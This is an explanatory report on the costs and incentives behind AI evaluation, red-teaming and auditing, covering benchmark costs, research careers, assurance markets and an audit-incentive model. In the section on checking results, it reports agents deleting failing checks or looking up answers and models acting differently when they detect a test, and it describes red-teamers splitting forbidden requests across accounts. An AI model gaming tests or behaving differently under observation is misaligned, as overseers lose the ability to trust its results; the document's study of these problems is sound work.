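# Why AI evaluation, red-teaming and auditing may be underfunded, and what has been tried

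## What evaluation, red-teaming and auditing work involves

AI evaluation is the structured testing of AI systems to find out what they can do, what they tend to do and what people can make them do. Red-teaming and auditing usually accompany it. Red-teamers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm so that its developer can find and fix the faults. Auditors check a developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard and report their conclusions. Companies and governments use the results when deciding whether to release, buy or restrict an AI system.

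Many people in the field think this work gets too little money, talent and credit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Others think testing already draws attention away from the theory that safe AI will need. The dispute depends partly on what the work consists of, and partly on what someone would have to show to establish that it is underfunded.

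Experts define evaluation and auditing differently. In Frazier, Jones and Patja's *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing* (2024), Jones, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, recalled that some experts he had interviewed treated audits as a kind of evaluation, while others treated evaluation as a part of auditing. A benchmark is more clearly defined as a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Jones's example was a few hundred history exam questions with known answers. An evaluation can include a benchmark, but it can also consist of an expert exploring a system for ten hours to see what they find. Auditors check against criteria set in advance, and they may examine the company's staff and procedures as well as the model.

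Red-teaming closely resembles penetration testing in computer security, in which a company hires experts to break into its own systems under agreed rules. Brundage and colleagues point out that, with both methods, an easy break-in proves that the defences are weak, but a failed one proves much less, because a real attacker with more time and money might still succeed.

### One evaluation from start to finish

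Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and an outside evaluator wants to know whether it would help a person with little skill break into a company's network. The evaluator begins with a threat model, an account of who might do harm with the system and how. Beth Barnes, co-founder of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities), described the next steps in a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. The evaluator uses the threat model to work out which activities the harm would involve. In this case, they are mapping the network, finding a weak point, writing code to exploit it and getting away with the data. The evaluator must then turn each activity into a task that a computer can run and score many times. Nobody can let the model commit a real crime, so security specialists build a mock network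 with a planted flaw. The test loses some realism because the mock network is tidier than a real one.

Before building a new test, an evaluator looks for a suitable existing one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives advice on this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to write down exactly what they want to measure and to inspect the test questions by hand. It also warns against "saturated" tests, on which the best models score so high that the results no longer distinguish them.

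When no existing test fits, evaluators often pay contractors to build tasks. *Bounty*, an undated call for task-builders, offered $3,000 for a task that would take a software engineer on $100 an hour ten hours to solve. That is three times what the engineer would earn for solving it. A bonus for filling a gap in the collection could raise the payment to $4,500. At those rates, fifty such tasks would cost $150,000 to $225,000.

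Hard cybersecurity tasks can cost far more. In the Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, chief executive of the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a tougher version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws, called zero-days, for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. This is one executive's figure for an unusually demanding test. One AI company dismissed his concern, saying its model could find new flaws on the open internet by itself.

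To interpret a score of 40%, an evaluator needs to know how hard the tasks are for people, so the next expense is a human baseline. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR had professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt tasks in the same computer environment as the AI agents (systems that use tools and take many steps on their own). METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. It used 286 of about 460 attempts, excluding failures, attempts on tasks outside its selection, and attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

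Even careful human baselines are open to dispute. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a contractor who had built one of the tasks objected that human testers could drop tasks when they were stuck, and that most effectively had to stop at eight hours, while METR averaged only successful runs. This average leaves out people who would have finished later, so it can make a hard task look shorter than it is. Baselines also become more expensive as models improve and longer tasks are needed, since a task that takes a professional two weeks costs two weeks' pay for every human attempt. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most tasks in its original collection took contractors eight hours or less, and even the expanded collection was nearly saturated by early 2026.

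Once the tasks and baselines are ready, engineers try to get the model's best performance by adjusting its instructions, its tools and the amount of reasoning it does. This is called capability elicitation. The International Network suggests that evaluators explore with a handful of tasks, tune on 70 to 80% of the tasks, and hold back the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. Tuning and scoring on the same tasks risks overstating what the model can do.

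The next step, running the tests, has the best-documented costs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran nine models through nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for many other tests, and *EarlyEval* (2026) and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) add cost figures for coding and other agent benchmarks.

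| What one evaluation covers | Cost of running it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of an agent through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems | Several hundred dollars | *EarlyEval* |
| One agent on eight agent benchmarks | About $800 (median) | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* |
| One agent on GAIA, a test of general assistants | $7.80 to $2,829 | Hugging Face |
| One agent on PaperBench, which requires it to replicate 20 research papers | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |
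| Nine models on nine benchmarks, eight runs each instead of one | About $320,000 | Hugging Face |

The cost of running a single benchmark varies with the price of the model, the length of its reasoning and the software that supplies its tools. Higher spending often does not improve the score. Hugging Face found that on one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to test got 40% of the tasks right and another that cost $171 got 42%. *The Price of Progress* (2025) documents a rise in the overall cost of benchmarking even as the price of running a model at a given level of ability falls. Researchers report costs unevenly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI systems for robots, gives one of the fuller examples, in which a single set of robot-handling tests took 99,000 calls to six models and cost $4,936.

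Running an evaluation often costs less than the earlier steps. One pass through a finished benchmark may cost less than building a single new task. Running the evaluation becomes the larger expense when evaluators need many repeats or when the tasks involve training new models.

After the runs, researchers have to check whether the score measures what it is meant to measure. Agents sometimes look up the answers online or delete the checks that they are failing. In the original version of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of them. Models may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. Researchers therefore read transcripts of the runs, often using a second model to flag suspicious ones, and compare a sample of that model's judgements with those of people. This takes skilled labour, and common standards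 for it are new. NIST, the United States' standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in early 2026 that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

The evaluator's final report gives the result, its margin of error and the settings used. Outsiders may see only part of this report. Evaluators and developers settle publication rights in private contracts, according to Brundage and colleagues, and the findings most often reach the public through a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's properties and risks.

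In the imagined case, red-teamers would meanwhile attack the version meant for release, for example by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and sending them from several accounts. An auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own safety policy and whether its public claims about its safeguards were true. The auditor would need internal documents, interviews with staff, and sometimes access to the model's inner workings. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits. Each higher level costs more because the auditors rely less on the company's word.

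### Who does the work

Developers' own teams test their models throughout training and before release, with more computing power, staff and access than any outsider. Among non-profits, METR focuses on what models can do unaided, SecureBio on biological risks, and Transluce on methods that look inside the model. Firms such as EquiStamp, Gray Swan and Haize Labs sell evaluation or red-teaming services. Governments have their own testers, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety problems that developers then addressed before release. Academics build many of the benchmarks. They mostly test publicly available products, because developers decide who can access unreleased models.

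### Three contrasts

Arguments about funding often conflate several overlapping distinctions. Theoretical safety work mainly produces proofs, formal models or conceptual arguments, while applied safety work deals with existing systems. Evaluation, red-teaming and auditing are all applied, but so is building a filter that blocks dangerous requests. A count of applied work will therefore overstate the amount of testing. Filan suggested to Barnes that evaluators reason about tasks because nobody has a good theory of how neural networks think, and she broadly agreed. On that account, the lack of theory is one reason for testing, so the two kinds of work do not simply compete.

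The distinction between methods and measurement is separate from the one between theory and applied work. Methods work produces a new model, algorithm or technique, while measurement produces findings about existing systems or tools for obtaining such findings. Inventing a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) is applied methods work, and counting how often ten existing defences fail is applied measurement. Proving how many trials it takes to rule out a given failure rate is theoretical work that supports measurement. A conference that prefers new methods to measurement therefore does not necessarily prefer theory to applied work.

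Commercial capability testing and safety testing are harder to tell apart from outside because they can use the same benchmark. A company choosing a programming assistant wants to know how well the model usually performs with its safeguards on, at a price the company can afford. A safety evaluator using the same coding problems may want to know the most the model could do for a determined attacker, or the worst it might do once in ten thousand runs. These questions require different test settings and different statistics, such as an average for the buyer and a worst case for the safety evaluator. A large sum spent on commercial testing can reveal very little about safety, so a total for "AI evaluation" that combines the two is a poor guide to how much is spent on either.

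### What underinvestment means

Evaluation receives too little investment if an extra dollar or hour of work would do more good there than where it now goes. Neither total spending on evaluation nor its share of a larger budget is enough to establish this, because neither measures how much good additional spending would do.

Spending more on running a benchmark can quickly stop adding much information. In 2022 a Stanford team released HELM, a broad set of tests for language models, and running 30 models through it reportedly cost about $100,000. According to Hugging Face, Perlitz and colleagues later found that a hundredth or even a two-hundredth of the computing would have put the models in nearly the same order, so anyone who only wanted the ranking could have come close for $1,000 or less. Duplicate runs also add little, yet developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay for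 them because nobody shares the detailed results.

The same sum can be far too little to answer a different question. Hugging Face cites an agent that succeeded 60% of the time on a single run but only 25% of the time when it had to succeed on eight runs in a row. Someone deciding whether to rely on that agent would learn a great deal from the seven extra runs. But the shortcuts that made HELM cheap save much less on agents, cutting costs by a factor of two to three and a half at best.

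Money may also be the wrong thing to measure. A bigger grant will not produce a better test if the evaluator cannot get access to the model, or gets it only a few days before release. Evidence for underinvestment has to come from what additional tests found, whether they changed anyone's decisions, and what the same people and money would otherwise have achieved.

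## The view that research careers reward methods and theory over measurement

One explanation for a shortage of evaluation is that the work is bad for a researcher's career. Proponents point out that universities and company laboratories hire and promote largely on publications and citations, and argue that new models, algorithms and theorems bring in more of both than careful testing does. If they are right, larger grants for evaluation may achieve less than expected, because able researchers will avoid the work or leave it as soon as they can.

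Suppose a doctoral student has a year to spend on one of two projects. She could invent a defence against jailbreaks, show that it beats earlier defences on a standard test, and submit the paper to a conference. Or she could take over a jailbreak benchmark that its creators no longer maintain, correct its mistakes, replace the questions that have leaked onto the internet, and rerun ten published defences on it. The second project might be more useful to developers. But reviewers want novelty, and a repaired benchmark is deliberately similar to the old one. If she finds that most of the defences work about as well as their inventors claimed, she has little new to report. Future users of the repaired benchmark may well cite its original creators instead of her. A hiring committee that counts papers and citations would then prefer a student who had chosen the defence, even if both had worked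 equally hard and well.

Practitioners have said directly that building models brings prestige and jobs. The claims about repairs and negative results are plausible but rest more on inference.

### Interviews about data work

Much of the testimony comes from a study of data rather than evaluation. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people who were building AI systems for uses where mistakes can do serious harm, such as cancer diagnosis, road safety and preventing poaching. The interviews took place between May and July 2020 and lasted about 75 minutes each. Twenty-three interviewees were in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 were in the United States and 14 were in East and West African countries. The researchers asked where the data came from, how people judged its quality, what went wrong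 later and what the incentives were. Two of them then read the material independently and sorted the answers into themes.

Interviewees said that building models brought prestige and advancement, because a new model could lead to a paper, then citations, then a job or research residency. Collecting, cleaning and documenting data took a lot of time, but employers found this work hard to track and rarely rewarded it. University courses added to the problem by mostly using small, clean datasets and teaching students little about collecting their own.

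Nearly all the interviewees (92%) had experienced at least one "data cascade", the researchers' term for a data problem that causes a series of worse problems later. In one case, developers trained models to detect eye disease on spotless images, and the models failed in use when specks of dust appeared. In another, a team predicted where poachers would strike, but patrollers said the predictions were wrong. Most poaching attacks were missing from the data.

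The usual accuracy test would have missed the fault in the poaching system, because the developers would have drawn the test cases from the same incomplete records. This is the study's clearest link to evaluation, since a benchmark is also a dataset with an answer key, and somebody has to do the slow work of making sure it represents what it is supposed to measure.

Still, the study supports the argument about academic careers less directly than its title suggests. Only nine of the 53 interviewees worked in academia, while 28 worked at startups, where deadlines and clients unwilling to pay for good data also hindered data work. The researchers recruited partly through professional networks and personal contacts, so the percentages describe the interviewees, not the whole field. The interview topics did not include red-teaming or auditing.

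Sambasivan and colleagues attribute cascades in 32.1% of cases to "conflicting reward systems". By this they mostly mean the incentives of nurses, farmers and patrollers whom developers asked to collect data on top of their ordinary jobs, for little or no extra pay, rather than academic credit. One community health worker in India lost interest after careful recording made no difference to a salary of 3,000 rupees a month. Changing how conferences treat evaluation papers would not address that problem.

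### How benchmarks came to organise AI research

The history of AI research complicates the career argument, because for decades researchers have advanced by doing well on tests. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace how this came about, drawing on archives, 45 interviews with people from universities, companies and government, and an analysis of 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018.

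From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US defence research agency DARPA gave large grants to a small group of AI researchers and asked for little in return. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history the agency commissioned, they relied on signs such as how nervous a speaker looked and how other grant holders reacted. Researchers disagreed about what intelligence was and had no accepted way to settle it. When commercial AI products disappointed their buyers in the late 1980s, much of the money disappeared.

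In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed that research teams run their programs on recordings they had never heard, and that the agency count how many words each program transcribed correctly. The winner would get the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. In the first competition, in 1987, a statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat a Carnegie Mellon University system that followed hand-written rules. The following year, with five more teams invited, the statistical approach won decisively over the rules. These measured results raised the standing of an approach that, as one of its builders recalled, linguists who cared about theory had dismissed as "dumb engineering".

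Competitions of this kind spread to other branches of AI. Koch and Peterson write that a record benchmark score eventually replaced theoretical novelty as a necessary condition for acceptance at the main machine-learning venues, although it was not always sufficient. Their account seriously weakens the claim that research careers reward theory over measurement, at least in mainstream machine learning.

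The change became more pronounced after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its design was similar to that of a 1989 network, but its creators had used graphics chips to make it far larger. Publications on deep learning, the family of methods that includes AlexNet, then rose steeply, while the number on rival methods stayed roughly flat. Koch and Peterson argue that the safest career move was to start from the method with the best score and improve it slightly.

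Some researchers regretted the loss of theory. When Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted an award in 2017 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, they compared deep learning to alchemy because its practitioners could build systems that worked but could not explain them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that refusing to use a method until there was a theory for it was like looking for lost keys only under the street light.

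Koch and Peterson's evidence shows what researchers worked on better than it shows why. Paper counts show that deep learning took over, but cheaper computing and larger datasets would have pushed people towards it whatever reviewers wanted. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related preprint, describes the two causes as reinforcing each other, because large networks were unusually good at raising accuracy scores and so opaque that researchers found it hard to judge them any other way. Neither account compares how often people who built methods and people who built tests were hired or promoted.

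Calling record scores "necessary" may also be too strong. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, recall the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic images by training two networks against each other. The paper did not claim that its images were better than those from existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

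Several recent critics of benchmarks rely on the same history by Koch and Peterson, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, quotes Koch and Peterson's conclusion about safe career choices, and Lotfi and colleagues cite the pair in their own account of how benchmarking began.

A weaker version of the career argument still holds. A field can judge nearly every paper by a benchmark score yet give most of the credit to the people with the highest scores, rather than to those who build, check or maintain the benchmarks. Machine learning managed for a long time with fairly casual tests. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes them as the product of common sense and intuition, and notes that researchers put test data online for everyone to use when statisticians would have locked it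 away, but the practice worked surprisingly well.

Casual tests can be good enough for finding out which of two methods is better, but they are much less adequate for deciding whether a system is safe to release. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) argues that the usual fixed benchmarks are doubtful guides to how systems behave in real use, and that the field still has to establish the institutions and norms that safety testing has in aerospace and pharmaceuticals. If this is right, researchers still earn credit under a system that developed when rough measurement was enough.

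### Famous benchmarks and ordinary ones

Some people who build benchmarks do become famous, which seems to count against even the weaker version of this view. Machine-learning researchers call one set of mathematics problems "Hendrycks-math", after Dan Hendrycks, one of its creators. Jason Wei's *Successful language model evals* discusses this test and several others that almost every developer of language models has used. Wei has built benchmarks himself, including one at Google that several leading companies later included in their test suites.

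Wei counts a test as successful if researchers trust it and use it in papers that report breakthroughs. He recommends at least 1,000 questions, very few errors, a single overall score and a subject that people already think important. The test should also be easy to run, and hard enough that models do not reach top scores too soon. Even a test like this needs other people to promote it. Each successful test became well known when a prominent paper claimed a breakthrough on it. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that paper was about "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Wei usually offers to run a new test on other people's models, because they will promote it if their model does well. He also advises getting managers to ask their staff to use it.

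So a benchmark's creator can earn a lot of credit, but much of it depends on someone else's new method. Wei also built a less successful benchmark of microscope images of diseased tissue, which attracted only 40 citations and little interest outside medical imaging. This is weak evidence that careers favour methods, because a new method for reading the same images might also have stayed within the specialty. Showing that they do would require comparing ordinary benchmark papers with ordinary methods papers. Wei does not make this comparison, but he has done both kinds of work, and he judges that evaluation is "usually not rewarded as much as modeling work".

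His recipe for success also fits some kinds of evaluation much better than others. He faults Stanford's HELM for having too many metrics, although someone deciding whether to deploy a model may need several. A thousand questions is a reasonable target for an exam, but a thousand ten-hour tasks would cost $3 million at the basic *Bounty* rate. Evaluators who test for knowledge of biological weapons cannot safely publish all their questions. A red-teamer who breaks into an unreleased model may help its developer fix a fault without producing anything other researchers can cite. An auditor's findings usually concern one company. The fame of a few benchmark authors is therefore weak evidence of how red-teaming, auditing, and expensive or secret safety tests are rewarded.

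It contains little about upkeep either. Wei used a question-answering test called Natural Questions for a long time, but stopped when GPT-4 became so accurate that its apparent mistakes were more likely to be errors in the answer key. Stopping was sensible for him, but it did not correct the answer key for other users. Lotfi and colleagues cite a study of sixty language-model benchmarks in which saturation had become normal, and they report that researchers generally respond by making new benchmarks. Making a new benchmark gives researchers a new paper, which repairing an old one may not. This is the best indication that upkeep goes unrewarded, though researchers would also have good reason to replace tests that had become too easy.

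### Theory and measurement in AI safety

The complaint about theory instead comes from early AI safety research. Many early researchers worked on mathematical and philosophical questions, such as how an ideally rational machine would pursue its goals, and they often published outside machine-learning conferences. They had a practical reason to focus on theory, because the systems that worried them did not yet exist and nobody could test them.

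In 2022 Hendrycks, then finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, and Thomas Woodside, a Yale undergraduate, criticised this tradition in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of online essays, for making little progress, not settling on concrete research problems, and being unable to absorb large numbers of new researchers. They also thought deep learning was hard to describe with the mathematical precision some safety researchers wanted. They proposed that safety researchers work as machine learning researchers do, by breaking a distant goal into small problems, measuring each contribution objectively, and having to convince anonymous reviewers. They considered designing a good metric especially valuable because it allowed many people to make visible progress in an area that had been confused.

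Hendrycks and Woodside also objected to reasoning about safety only at the extremes, for example by assuming an infinitely powerful adversary. A method that fails against such an adversary might still make a real system safer, and they considered an improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% safe highly valuable. They presented their approach as a complement to existing work, including theory. They also criticized some applied work, warning that researchers who experimented on deep learning systems often made them more capable in the name of safety.

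In an opinion published by the *Alignment Newsletter*, Hendrycks wrote that he would try to win over machine-learning researchers with interesting problems instead of philosophical arguments, and try to make work on safer systems "rewarded with prestige". He evidently thought the usual system of academic credit could be made to support safety work, whereas a strong believer in the career argument would expect that system to get in the way.

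Some evidence suggests that safety researchers held theorists in high regard. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes Paul Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center, as the most respected researcher in most of the field's circles, though it doubts that his attempt to make progress through mathematical proofs would succeed. But this is one critic's impression of one person, and some of Christiano's reputation may come from having led the alignment team at OpenAI. It doesn't show that theorists typically found it easier to get jobs or grants than evaluators did.

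The early preference for theory and the complaint about it are both now out of date. When Hendrycks and Woodside were writing, advocates of safety benchmarks felt they had to make the case for them. *Race to the Top Benchmarks for AI Safety* argued that benchmarks should be a high priority and gave reasons to expect too few of them. Since then, METR, the UK AI Security Institute and commercial testers have made it possible to work on evaluation full time. NeurIPS has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021.

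By 2026, four years later, critics were making the opposite complaint. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmark culture makes it hard for conceptual and exploratory work to survive, including the work needed to make AI safe. They say researchers can check against facts whether a machine recognises a cat, but people have to deliberate about what it means for a machine to be aligned or safe. Their paper does not measure how much conceptual work has been lost.

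The evidence on careers therefore comes from two communities with different ideas of good work. In mainstream machine learning, methods that beat a benchmark have earned more credit than data work and probably more than most measurement, but they have also pushed theory aside. Early AI safety researchers held theory in high regard, but the evidence for this is mostly testimony from people who wanted something other than theory. The single claim that careers reward "methods and theory" hides that theorists and method-builders often competed for the same credit. A bias towards methods also doesn't show that theory outranks applied safety work today, since the inventor of a new safety filter could benefit from the bias that disadvantages an evaluator.

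Good measurement also needs conceptual work. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, a guide for benchmark builders, says the hardest part is turning a vague idea into something measurable. To test whether a model is honest, for example, an evaluator must first decide whether a confident mistake counts as a lie. Other researchers may use a good definition for years, but a reviewer who sees only another dataset may give the evaluator little credit for it.

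## The view that no one has enough reason to pay for evaluation

A second explanation for a shortage of evaluation is that no one has enough reason to pay for it. Many researchers would do the work, whatever reviewers thought of their papers, if companies and governments offered good salaries and steady contracts. But whoever commissions a test pays its full cost, while the benefits can spread across many people.

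Suppose a test of an AI model costs 10, and its result is worth 2 to each of the 20 companies that use the model, because it shows them which tasks not to trust the model with. The result is worth 40 in total, four times the cost of the test. But no company will pay 10 for something worth 2 to it, so nobody runs the test. The result is a public good, because many people can use it at once and it is hard to keep from those who haven't paid. The companies could split the cost and pay 0.5 each, but any one of them would do better by letting the other 19 pay and reading the result for free.

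Companies could also spend too much on evaluation. If a test costs 10 and the result is worth 12 to each of 20 companies, all 20 might commission the same test privately, spending 200 in total when they could have shared one test for 10.

The developer could solve this problem because it already deals with all 20 companies. It could pay 10 for the test and charge each company 1 more for a tested model, which would bring in 20. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, an independent product-testing organisation, as evidence that companies in other industries will pay for certification if people avoid products without it. Charging more for tested models can work in AI only if the benefits of the test go mainly to the developer's customers and those customers can tell whether the test was any good.

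### Harm to outsiders

Suppose the test is still worth 40, but only 8 of that goes to customers. The other 32 goes to people who have never dealt with the developer, such as patients at a hospital that criminals might attack with the model's help. Even if the customers cooperated perfectly, they would pay no more than 8, and the developer would lose at least 2 by running the test. Economists call effects on people outside a transaction "externalities." The problem is likely to be worst for the dangers that most concern safety evaluators, because the victims of a major cyberattack or an engineered disease would mostly be outsiders.

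Competition between developers makes this harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues point out that audits always cost something, so developers who agree to them bear an expense that rivals can avoid by refusing. One developer's carelessness can also hurt the others. Distrust after the 2008 Chinese milk scandal spread to other companies and lasted for years, and the Three Mile Island accident set back the whole nuclear industry. AI developers therefore share an interest in one another's safety, which is a reason to fund testing jointly. But the industry's reputation is a public good, so each developer may prefer to let the others protect it.

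### Buyers who cannot judge a test

A developer that wants to charge more for a tested model also has to convince customers that the test is meaningful. If a rigorous audit costs 10 and a superficial one costs 1, but their reports look the same to customers, the developer has little commercial reason to buy the rigorous one. Brundage and colleagues warn that this leads to adverse selection, in which careful developers pay more for safety than less careful ones that make similar claims.

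Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* compares buying AI with buying a car. A car buyer can look up crash ratings and stopping distances from independent tests, and a dealer who refused to provide them would lose the sale. An AI vendor can usually offer a benchmark score from controlled conditions, sometimes for the underlying model and not the product on sale, without losing the sale. This gives vendors a reason to improve the score instead of the product. Resaro sells AI testing, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, but the comparison does identify a real difference, because stopping distance means the same thing for every car, while a medical transcription tool and a customer-service chatbot can fail in quite different ways.

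### What studies of demand have found

Most of the direct evidence about buyers concerns "assurance", a broad trade term for audits, red-teaming and other checks on AI systems. In March 2026 the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, researchers and civil-society groups, published *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, a study of why organisations buy so little assurance from outsiders. The study attributes existing demand to regulation, legal liability and market expectations. It concludes that demand falls short of the value of independent assurance, and that assurers often cannot get the access they need to systems and documents.

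The reasons it gives only partly match the public-good argument. Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, summarises five of them:

- Many organisations don't know what could go wrong with their AI systems.
- Others know the risks but have never heard that they can hire someone independent to check.
- Some are waiting to see what regulators will require.
- Developers worry about showing outsiders their models and trade secrets.
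- Developers also have testing teams of their own.

None of these is free-riding. A company that has never heard of assurance is not waiting for a competitor to pay for it, and better information alone might persuade it to buy. Under the public-good argument, by contrast, even well-informed buyers would pay too little. Separately, if in-house teams test well, low demand for outside evaluators need not mean that there is too little testing. Wahl responds that independent checks are more credible to users, regulators and the public. He works for Armilla, which sells AI liability insurance, and a colleague of his took part in the 2025 workshop that informed the study.

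The Partnership on AI based its series of reports on consultations, which can identify plausible obstacles but cannot show how much each one matters. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* gives some rough numbers from a workshop that the organisation held in Glasgow with the UK's National Physical Laboratory. 52% of those attending listed low demand among the biggest gaps in the field. Of 76 people asked which remedies looked most promising, 46% chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency, such as public registers of AI uses and systems for reporting incidents. Insurance and legal protection for assured systems were less popular.

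People who attend assurance workshops tend to believe in assurance, and some sell it. The same caution applies to *Ensuring Trustworthy AI*, from the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators. It records a widespread view among assurance providers that regulators could help drive demand, and that many firms may not realise how important outside checks are. Providers know a lot about why firms turn them down, but they are unlikely to conclude that those firms made the right decision.

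Customers may well be right to hesitate if nobody can show that an assessment will improve their systems. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed and tried out an assessment that gives some idea of what a buyer would get. The assessor interviews people in each role around a system, from executives to users, and collects its data, code and documents. The assessor then grades both how the organisation built the system and the results, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and recommends improvements.

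The researchers tested the method on two systems. One labelled business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people involved with it. They also gave six experienced practitioners a ten-minute presentation of the method and asked their opinions. They report early evidence that the method is usable and can find problems specific to a system. But the firm had already withdrawn the document tool, so the assessment came too late to affect its use there. The researchers say that a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study that follows organisations over time. They also cite earlier work in which about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

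Kim and colleagues' interviews illustrate how easily an assessment can leave out people who are harmed by a system they neither build nor use. They list affected communities among the groups an assessor should consult, but all 11 people they interviewed about the two systems were leaders, designers, developers, deployers or users.

### Developers that customers cannot influence

Brundage and colleagues expect markets to give developers some reason to pay for audits. A developer that passes a rigorous audit may find it easier to sell to governments and regulated industries. Its customers can rely on the audit instead of investigating the model themselves, and can point to it later as evidence that they took reasonable care.

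Customer pressure only affects companies that want to sell to customers. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a developer that has not made selling to businesses, or releasing anything, a priority. Other developers may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners, and it is unclear how much the market can discipline a young industry whose profits may be years away. Government purchasing rules would likewise not reach the developers that don't sell to governments. Brundage and colleagues therefore see a case for public requirements as well as market incentives, though they acknowledge that badly designed requirements could burden developers without improving safety.

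This argument is about which companies will escape scrutiny, and it can hold even if total spending on audits is high. If the most careful developers commission thorough audits and the least careful commission none, more money from customers will mostly fund more information about the companies that least needed checking.

### A model of paying for audits

A government could pay for audits itself, but it might be no better than other buyers at telling a rigorous auditor from a lax one. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem with evolutionary game theory, in which players occasionally try something new and tend to copy others who are earning more, rather than working out the best move in advance.

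The main version of the game has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. The government is not a player, but it decides how to reward auditors and requires every company to use an auditor. Auditors move first. A rigorous auditor invests in staff and tools, and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. A lax auditor doesn't invest and catches nobody. Without government money, lax auditors break even and rigorous ones lose 1 unit, because their extra costs exceed any extra fees.

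Companies compete in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market first. Each company sees which kind of auditor it has before choosing how to behave. It can develop its systems safely always, never, or only under a rigorous auditor. In the paper's main example, skipping precautions makes a company one and a half times as fast but carries a 60% risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains.

Under the payoff formulas, two safe competitors receive 49 units each, excluding a small short-term income that does not affect the results. Two unsafe competitors receive 30 each, so both would be better off if both were safe. But a safe company facing an unsafe rival loses the race and still bears the cost of its precautions, for a payoff of −1. Companies that cannot count on each other's caution therefore end up unsafe. Bova calls the range of conditions in which this happens the "dilemma zone".

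A rigorous auditor slows any unsafe company it catches to half the speed of a safe one. This raises the safe company's expected payoff against an unsafe rival from −1 to 39 and makes being safe the better choice whatever the rival does. Society would gain from rigorous auditing, but each auditor still earns more by being lax.

Suppose the government has 1.2 units to spend on auditors for each company they audit. It could pay a flat subsidy to every auditor. It could pay a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches, which Bova calls an "adversarial incentive". Or it could pay every auditor but take the money back if it later discovers an unsafe company that the auditor missed, which Bova calls a "vigilant incentive". With these numbers, the model gives the following profits.

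| How companies behave | Auditor | Flat subsidy | Bounty | Vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Rigorous | 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Always safe | Lax | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | Rigorous | 0.2 | −0.28 | −0.57 |
| Always unsafe | Lax | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe only under a rigorous auditor | Rigorous | 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Safe only under a rigorous auditor | Lax | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

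The flat subsidy adds the same amount to every auditor's profits, so it can keep auditors in business but gives them no reason to be rigorous. The bounty looks more efficient because the government pays only when an auditor catches unsafe behavior, but an auditor good enough to deter that behavior has none to catch, so it earns no bounty and loses its investment.

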